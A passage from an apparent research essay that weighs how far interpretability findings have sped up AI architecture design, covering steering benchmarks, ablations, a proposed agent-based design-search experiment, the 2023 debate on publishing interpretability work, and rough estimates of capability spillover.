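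Comparisons with simple baselines are further along in steering. They don't test architecture choices directly, but they show how interpretability methods can perform against alternatives. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a model must follow an instruction while including a given concept in its answer. Prompting and fine-tuning often beat the interpretability methods, and sparse autoencoders did poorly.

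Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly dispute this in *Steering LLMs?*. They used labelled data to choose and name the autoencoder's components, and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. So the original comparison probably understated how well the method works. But the method needed labelled data to get that close, and an engineer who has labelled data could simply fine-tune.

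*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tests whether more interpretable autoencoders are better for steering. Across 90 autoencoders, the rank correlation between interpretability and usefulness for steering was about 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the more interpretable of two autoencoders was also the more useful about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Choosing components by their measured effect on the model's output improved steering by 52.5 per cent on average over the best earlier method, and the correlation then fell to about zero.

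### What an ablation leaves out

An ablation removes a part of a model, retrains the model and compares the results. Cheng and colleagues did this for the parts of Engram, and the Canon comparisons have the same form. An ablation estimates

$$\Delta_{\text{module}} = L_{\text{without module}} - L_{\text{with module}},$$

which is how much the module lowers the loss. It does not reveal whether the designers would have thought of the module without a particular finding. Primer shows why this matters for Canon layers. However large the gain from a short convolution, automated search had found a related use for it without anyone's theory of information flow.

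Most of the advantage that Gated DeltaNet's correction rule appears to give over simple linear attention disappears once both models have direct access to neighbouring tokens. An ablation can therefore lead researchers to credit the wrong part of an architecture.

*HydraHead* (2026) raises the same problem. It uses activation patching and related methods to work out what individual attention heads in a trained model do, and bases a hybrid of several kinds of attention on the results, which is a grade 3 premise. A drop in scores when the hybrid is removed would show that the hybrid works. Testing whether the analysis of heads helped would require a comparison with a hybrid that assigns the same kinds of attention to the same number of heads at random, as *Zoology* did with positions.

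To show counterfactual influence, an interpretability finding has to lead to better choices than engineers make by trying something, looking at the score and adjusting. A random control is still not enough to measure this, because engineers do not choose at random.

### The missing experiment

With coding agents, researchers can repeat a design search many times under controlled conditions. In *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 made one change at a time to a small transformer, trained it for five minutes, and kept the change if the result improved. Each search ran for about 100 trials. The controls were randomly chosen architectures, the unmodified default, and an agent that could tune only the training settings. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) gives its language model and its conventional search 160 evaluations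 each. Neither study compares searches with and without access to interpretability findings, but either could be adapted to do so.

The experiment would need at least four groups of searches, all with the same agent, starting model and budget:

- Agents in the first group see only the code and the results of their earlier trials.
- The second group also gets scores on synthetic tasks such as recall.
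- A third group gets findings about the starting model's internals, for example which heads do nothing useful and how many layers it takes to resolve a name.
- The last group gets a report of the same length and style with the findings scrambled, so that heads and layers have the wrong descriptions.

The second group matters because *Zoology* and the Canon work reached their diagnoses without looking inside a model. If synthetic scores help as much as internal findings, the benefit comes from better tests. The scrambled report tests whether any report helps agents simply by encouraging them to try more varied ideas.

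The budget has to include the computation used to produce the findings. If analysing the model takes as much computation as 20 trials, the third group should get 80 trials when the first gets 100. Tuning has to be equal too. According to Allen-Zhu, new optimizers that reportedly saved 29 to 50 per cent of training saved at most 9 per cent once Wen and colleagues had tuned the older ones properly.

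The main result would be the number of trials each group needs to reach the same loss. If uninformed agents need 150 trials to match what informed agents achieve in 100, the findings have saved a third of the trials. This would directly measure the kind of gain Orgad and colleagues hope for when they say that interpretability could narrow the range of changes worth trying.

Keeping the findings from one group of agents would be harder than running the groups. GPT-5.4's training data almost certainly covered induction heads, so experimenters cannot withhold that finding from it. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, the language model's starting designs alone beat the best published baseline on ten tasks, which suggests how much such models have already learned about architectures. The experiment would therefore need new findings, either published after the agent's training data ended or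 obtained from the starting model during the experiment. A null result would then apply only to new findings, and every agent and engineer may already have learned the most useful old ones.

The searches would take little compute. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups takes about 64 searches in each. With 100 five-minute trials per search and one processor per trial, four groups would take roughly 2,100 processor-hours, about a twentieth of what Allen-Zhu used for one 8-billion-parameter run. Checking the results would take more compute, because designs that win in five minutes may lose at scale. The experimenters would have to retrain a random sample of each group's winners at a much larger size, with several random starts, before claiming that the findings led to better architectures.

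## What the record implies for estimates of capability spillover

Capability spillover is the gain in general AI capability from research done for understanding or safety. It matters most to researchers who study models' internals to make them safer, because if their findings also help developers build more capable models, there may be less time to make those models safe. Nobody has run an experiment to measure how much interpretability findings speed up the design of better models, so estimates have to rely on the historical record. Researchers argued about the size of the spillover in LessWrong posts in 2023, when the main evidence was the H3 paper and its successor, Hyena.

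### The publication debate

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked when such research does more for capabilities than for alignment. They described three ways interpretability research could improve capabilities. An attempt to make a network more interpretable might also improve its performance, a finding might give engineers an idea, or interpretability tools might speed up each round of testing.

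They knew of no case of the first kind. For the second, they pointed to two recent papers that cited the induction head work as a core motivation, which the papers' authors had confirmed. The post links to the papers without naming them, but they were almost certainly H3 and Hyena, since Chan later wrote that worry about H3 had helped to prompt the post. Hobbhahn and Chan thought that, apart from these two cases, work on interpreting particular networks had been "counterfactually responsible for very few capability gains", and that most advances had come from high-level insights combined with trial and error.

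This record did not reassure them, because they thought interpretability's potential to improve models was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment. The lack of capability gains might only mean that the tools were still too crude to help with either. They recommended circulating the riskiest work among a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They considered foundational insights the riskiest, because these can change architectures or training. They considered detection methods such as probing less risky, and saw very little risk in another example of a known kind of circuit.

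The other researchers whose opinions the post collected disagreed widely. A contributor who gave his name as Richard thought that almost all such work should be published, and that people had far bigger things to worry about. Nanda thought interpretability had so far had little effect on capabilities or alignment, "mostly because we aren't very good at it". He wanted a large field that published freely. He worried about results that directly help capabilities researchers, and gave induction heads as an example, but he thought it would be paralysing to track indirect effects, such as a fundamental insight that someone else later builds on.

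Stephen Casper questioned treating interpretability as its own category of risk. He argued that the risk of basic insights is not specific to interpretability, and that different kinds of interpretability research carry different risks. He also noted that techniques that make networks easier to interpret usually make them perform worse. Another contributor, Lucius, attributed the poor record to the field having "barely figured out the first thing" about the insides of networks. He thought proper alignment would require enough understanding to write a language model about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. Because engineers had found current architectures mostly by guesswork, he expected such understanding to reveal much better ones.

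Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, took a similar view in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he thought secrecy would hinder its growth, so he did not ask it to close at once. But he expected it to find serious capability improvements before it had done enough for safety, and he wanted researchers to start keeping their work private before it found them. He considered it much more important to keep direct capabilities research private.

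One commenter on Soares's post thought he underestimated the harm of secrecy, because interpretability is partly about building tools, and tools improve when thousands of people use, complain about and change them. The commenter would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

### H3 as a test case

The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) presents H3 as a real example of a worry that had seemed mostly theoretical, that understanding a system can lead to a more capable one. Its author expected neither H3 nor Hyena to shorten the time to advanced AI by much, and doubted that this type of architecture would become the state of the art. The author still took the danger of publishing more seriously because of the example.

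Chan replied that H3 should not change anyone's mind much in either direction. Earlier papers had also credited interpretability, and as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or survived scaling. He cited Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the claim that simple methods with more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. When a reader asked which additions besides attention had lasted, the reply listed residual connections, better positional encodings and layer normalisation. Positional encodings are also Potts's example of what interpretability in the broad sense has achieved, so under that definition one of these exceptions counts as a success for the field.

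Chan also pointed out a weakness in his own evidence. If few advances last, the failure of one is a poor guide to the next, and a single success could have a very large effect.

Mamba changed Chan's view somewhat. In a March 2024 entry in *lawrencec's shortform*, he noted that Mamba's designers, too, cite mechanistic interpretability as an inspiration. It prompted them to consider what a state space model with fixed linear updates could not represent, and how to fix that. Chan's entry supplies, at least second-hand, the stated motivation that Orgad and colleagues' claim about Mamba needed, which puts Mamba at grade 3.

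Chan gave interpretability only a small share of the credit, because researchers had long used toy tasks to study models and Mamba's designers did not use the induction measure or the repeated-text test from Olsson and colleagues. But he called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete effects on capabilities. The earlier argument that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve the leading models now felt "substantially weaker" to him.

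He had good reason to be less confident. Gated DeltaNet, which also keeps a running summary of the text, now fills three of every four layers in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Its success shows that Chan and Nanda were too quick to dismiss this type of architecture. But the Qwen team justifies using it by the computation that attention requires on long texts, so its success does not show that the type was adopted because of induction heads.

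### Did anyone meet the challenge?

The most pointed sceptical argument appeared in the comments on another post by Soares, *Request* (2023). The post asked people to stop directly pushing the frontier of AI capabilities, but exempted researchers whose alignment work has capability gains as an unwanted side effect. One commenter replied that the two kinds of work are hard to separate, because a good interpretability tool is also a good debugging tool. Another claimed that transparency research had close to zero capability spillover, and asked for a single "substantial state-of-the-art advance" that it had decisively influenced. Someone offered Hyena, provided it lived up to its paper's claims.

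On the published evidence, the challenge is still open. Hyena did not meet it, since neither of the audited models contains a Hyena layer. Engram comes closer and is certainly substantial, because its tables hold about a quarter of the parameters of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Whether that model is state of the art depends on whether it is compared with all models or only with those of similar cost. "Decisively" is the hardest condition to meet, because it requires something close to counterfactual influence, and the case for that in Engram is weak.

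Even so, Engram weakens several claims from 2023:

- Chan's statement that no advance credited to interpretability had reached state-of-the-art models or survived scaling was reasonable at the time, but it is now out of date as a guide. Engram's tables grew more than thirtyfold between the research model and the deployed one. This also counts against applying the Bitter Lesson to every design that interpretability inspires. Potts rejects that application because such designs need not be highly customised, and a lookup table that grows with the model is a fair example.
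- In the H3 exchange, a commenter observed that all the papers using interpretability to advance capabilities seemed to rely on Anthropic's work on transformer circuits. Engram relies mainly on Patchscopes and related work on how models process names, so the influence no longer comes from one research programme.
- "Close to zero" now looks too strong as a description of the spillover, since at least one widely noticed design started from a finding. "Small" still fits.

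Engram does not contradict Hobbhahn and Chan's more careful claim, because they wrote about counterfactual responsibility and Engram has not reached grade 4. It also does not contradict Nanda's view that interpretability had had little effect so far, or the forecast that H3 itself would not become the state of the art. None of the participants appears to have published a reassessment since Engram came out.

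The commenter who issued the challenge also proposed measuring spillover by comparing a model's general capabilities and safety before and after an intervention to see which improved. This works for the first of Hobbhahn and Chan's routes, in which the research itself changes a model. It would miss Engram and H3, because the findings behind them changed no model. Olsson and colleagues would have recorded no gain on either measure, and the effect on capabilities appeared later in another team's model.

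### How many months is a finding worth?

For this second route, a rough estimate needs four quantities. Let $g$ be the efficiency gain from a technique, so that $g = 1.3$ means the same performance for $1/1.3$ of the computation. Let $r$ be the factor by which efficiency ordinarily improves in a year, and $p$ the probability that the technique would not have come when it did without the finding. The expected lead, in months, is

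$$\text{lead} = p \times 12\,\frac{\ln g}{\ln r},$$

and it lasts for a delay $D$, the time until someone would have found the technique anyway.

The estimate uses logarithms because efficiency gains multiply. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a 1.3-fold gain equals $\ln 1.3/\ln 3 = 0.24$ years, or about 2.9 months, of ordinary progress. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the technique depended on the finding, the expected lead is about 0.9 months. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same gain equals only 1.8 months of ordinary progress, and the expected lead falls to about 0.5 months.

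| Efficiency gain | Months of progress at 3x a year | At 6x a year | Expected lead in months at 3x, $p=0.3$ | At 6x, $p=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 7.5 | 4.6 |

The two rates are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer depends on them. Efficiency is hard to measure because the gain from a new method depends on model size, data and how well the engineers tuned the older method. A gain of 1.3 is plausible for a good architectural change. Models with Canon layers needed 25 to 32 per cent less text to reach the same exam score, a gain of about 1.3 to 1.5. But the new optimizers' claimed savings fell to 9 per cent once the older ones were properly tuned, a gain of only 1.1.

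Cheng and colleagues report Engram's benefit as lower loss and higher benchmark scores, so its efficiency gain is unknown and 1.3 is a stand-in. The 30 per cent is also a judgement. A reader who thinks the finding about names gave DeepSeek the confidence to run expensive comparisons might choose 60 per cent, which doubles the lead to 1.7 months at the slower rate. A reader who believes the team was already testing tables would choose a figure near zero.

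The length of the lead matters as much as its size. If DeepSeek did need the finding, and another team would otherwise have built a gated table a year later, models that use the technique are 2.9 months ahead for that year. A capability milestone that would have come six months into the year arrives 2.9 months sooner, but one that is three years away arrives on the same date, because by then everyone would have had the technique anyway. Averaged over five years, an expected lead of 0.9 months that lasts one year comes to about five days.

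This calculation probably understates the effect in one respect. Other teams build on a technique once it exists, as the Qwen team did with Engram's gate, so an early discovery can bring later ones forward too. The calculation also overstates the effect by assuming that the whole field adopts the technique at once. An advance at one developer moves the frontier only if that developer is already there or the leaders copy it. The calculation overstates the effect further by leaving out growth in spending on computation, because counting it would raise the yearly rate of progress and make every gain worth fewer months.

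The delay also bears on a common defence of risky work, that someone else would have done it soon. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects several arguments for advancing capabilities, including one that appeals to what others will do. Conjecture thinks that anyone who sees more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI should demand much stronger evidence than people usually do before speeding up progress. In the estimate above, the defence reduces the harm without removing it, because if another team is a month behind, the work still brings the advance forward by a month.

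The defence also misleads when several teams use it at once. If three teams are each a month from the same design, each can truthfully say that its own work makes almost no difference, yet if all three stopped, the design might be years away. The same formula would therefore give different answers for a single laboratory and for the whole field of interpretability. The field has a stronger defence in Engram's case, because N-Grammer was already out when Patchscopes appeared.

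### From a small past to an unknown future

Suppose the 30 per cent gain and the one-year delay are about right for a typical successful case. Interpretability would then have to produce about seven such gains every year to keep models six months ahead, the amount the commenter on Soares's post was willing to accept. The published record contains perhaps one such case in four years that reached a deployed model. Even if unpublished use made the number several times larger, the total would be well short of six months, so the record supports a low estimate for a typical year.

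But the typical year may not matter much. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that the impact of findings is heavy-tailed, with a few accounting for most of the total. Their example is superposition, the way networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions. A breakthrough there might lead to architectures that need a tenth of the computation. At a threefold improvement per year, a tenfold gain is worth about two years of progress, or nearly nine successive 1.3-fold gains.

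They warn that someone who publishes five minor things without causing harm should not conclude that a major publication would go well too. If each publication had a 45 per cent chance of causing harm, five in a row would still be harmless about one time in 20. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty but can still miss rare, large gains. Suppose that none of the 477 interpretability and analysis papers in Mosbach and colleagues' starting set led to a tenfold gain. The usual 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is then about three in 477, so the next 477 papers could contain three such findings without contradicting the record. Multiplied together, those three gains would outweigh about 26 gains of 1.3 times.

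Large findings may also be harder to replace. Many teams can reach a gain of 1.3 by trial and error, which makes both $p$ and $D$ small. A tenfold gain that requires understanding superposition might not be achievable any other way for years. All three factors would then be large, and estimates that multiply typical values would be far too low. But nobody has shown that such a gain exists, and Nanda guessed that research on questions like superposition is mostly harmless. He still thought superposition was worth studying regardless of the spillover.

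Lucius's explanation, that the field is young, adds a difficulty, because the statistics above assume that future papers will resemble past ones. If understanding has to pass some threshold before it is useful, the years below the threshold are no guide to the years above it. But this argument could be used to excuse any record. It would be more convincing if it predicted steady growth along the way, and there are faint signs of that. H3's layers appear in neither audited model, while Engram's tables are a large part of one. Two cases are too few to show a trend, though, and the field has grown a great deal since 2022, so more cases would be likely even if the average paper were no more useful.

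A commenter on Soares's post suggested another reason to expect growth. Tinkering with architectures gets more expensive as models get larger, so engineers may turn to interpretability for ideas when guessing costs too much. The Qwen team's complaint about slow evaluation supports the claim that tinkering gets harder, but the team asked for a better medium-sized test and didn't mention needing to know more about the network. Coding agents also make guessing easier at small scale, because they can run a hundred small trials without supervision.

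The third of Hobbhahn and Chan's routes, tools that speed up ordinary work, could matter more than any single finding, because the lead from a technique ends when others find it, while the gains from faster work accumulate. If interpretability tools made the development of new methods 5 per cent faster for five years, models would end up three months ahead, and they would stay ahead unless others would have built the same tools. Reaching the commenter's six months would take a speed-up of about 10 per cent. No one has measured this effect, and it would hardly show up in citations or technical reports, because researchers don't record there that a plot of activations saved them a week. The comparison of agents with and without access to findings would give a first estimate.

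### Spillover compared with safety benefit

Whether a line of research is worth doing depends on its safety benefit as well as its total spillover. One month of spillover may be worth accepting if the same work prevents a disaster, but not if it does nothing for safety. Hobbhahn and Chan claim that safety and capability benefits rise together, which would mean that low spillover is not by itself good news. The record fits their claim fairly well, since the list of capability gains is short and Potts could name no safety success in 2025. Soon afterwards, however, Anthropic removed test awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a crude method that has no obvious use for making models more capable.

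That example suggests that the ratio varies a lot between kinds of work, which is Casper's point about categories. The finding behind Engram is the opposite case, with a clear use in architecture and no evident one in safety. It might still help safety indirectly. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that capabilities gained through understanding may be better for alignment than those gained through scale, because the resulting models could be easier to understand. A model with some of its facts in a table is slightly easier to inspect, and Chen and colleagues could see which phrases opened the gates. But Hobbhahn and Chan also expected engineers to modify such designs by trial and error until the advantage disappeared, and nobody has yet used Engram's tables to make a model safer.

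The most pessimistic participant in the H3 exchange called the field net-bad. They argued that any advance can serve either alignment or capabilities, but that most will end up serving capabilities because alignment is harder and fewer people work on it. They noted that far more papers used interpretability to improve models than to align them, and recommended studying models' values instead of their workings in general.

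Another participant replied that this does not follow from alignment being harder. If capability gains are easy because there are many ways to get them, one more way adds little, but a workable method for a problem that has almost none could be very valuable. In the estimate above, $p$ and $D$ would be small for capabilities and large for alignment. Engram fits the claim about capabilities, since several teams were already working on tables. There is little evidence for or against the claim about alignment, and the participant did not claim to have any.

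Even a researcher who accepts the case for caution would have trouble acting on it, because the advice to hold back foundational insights and publish detection methods assumes that researchers can tell in advance which findings will help engineers. Patchscopes, a general method for reading a model's representations, would probably have looked fairly safe by Hobbhahn and Chan's criteria. The induction head work would have looked riskier, and it led to H3, which the audited models do not use. Researchers also learn that a finding was useful to engineers too late to withhold it, and the delay can be long. H3 came out in the same year as the induction head work, but Engram came out almost two years after Patchscopes.
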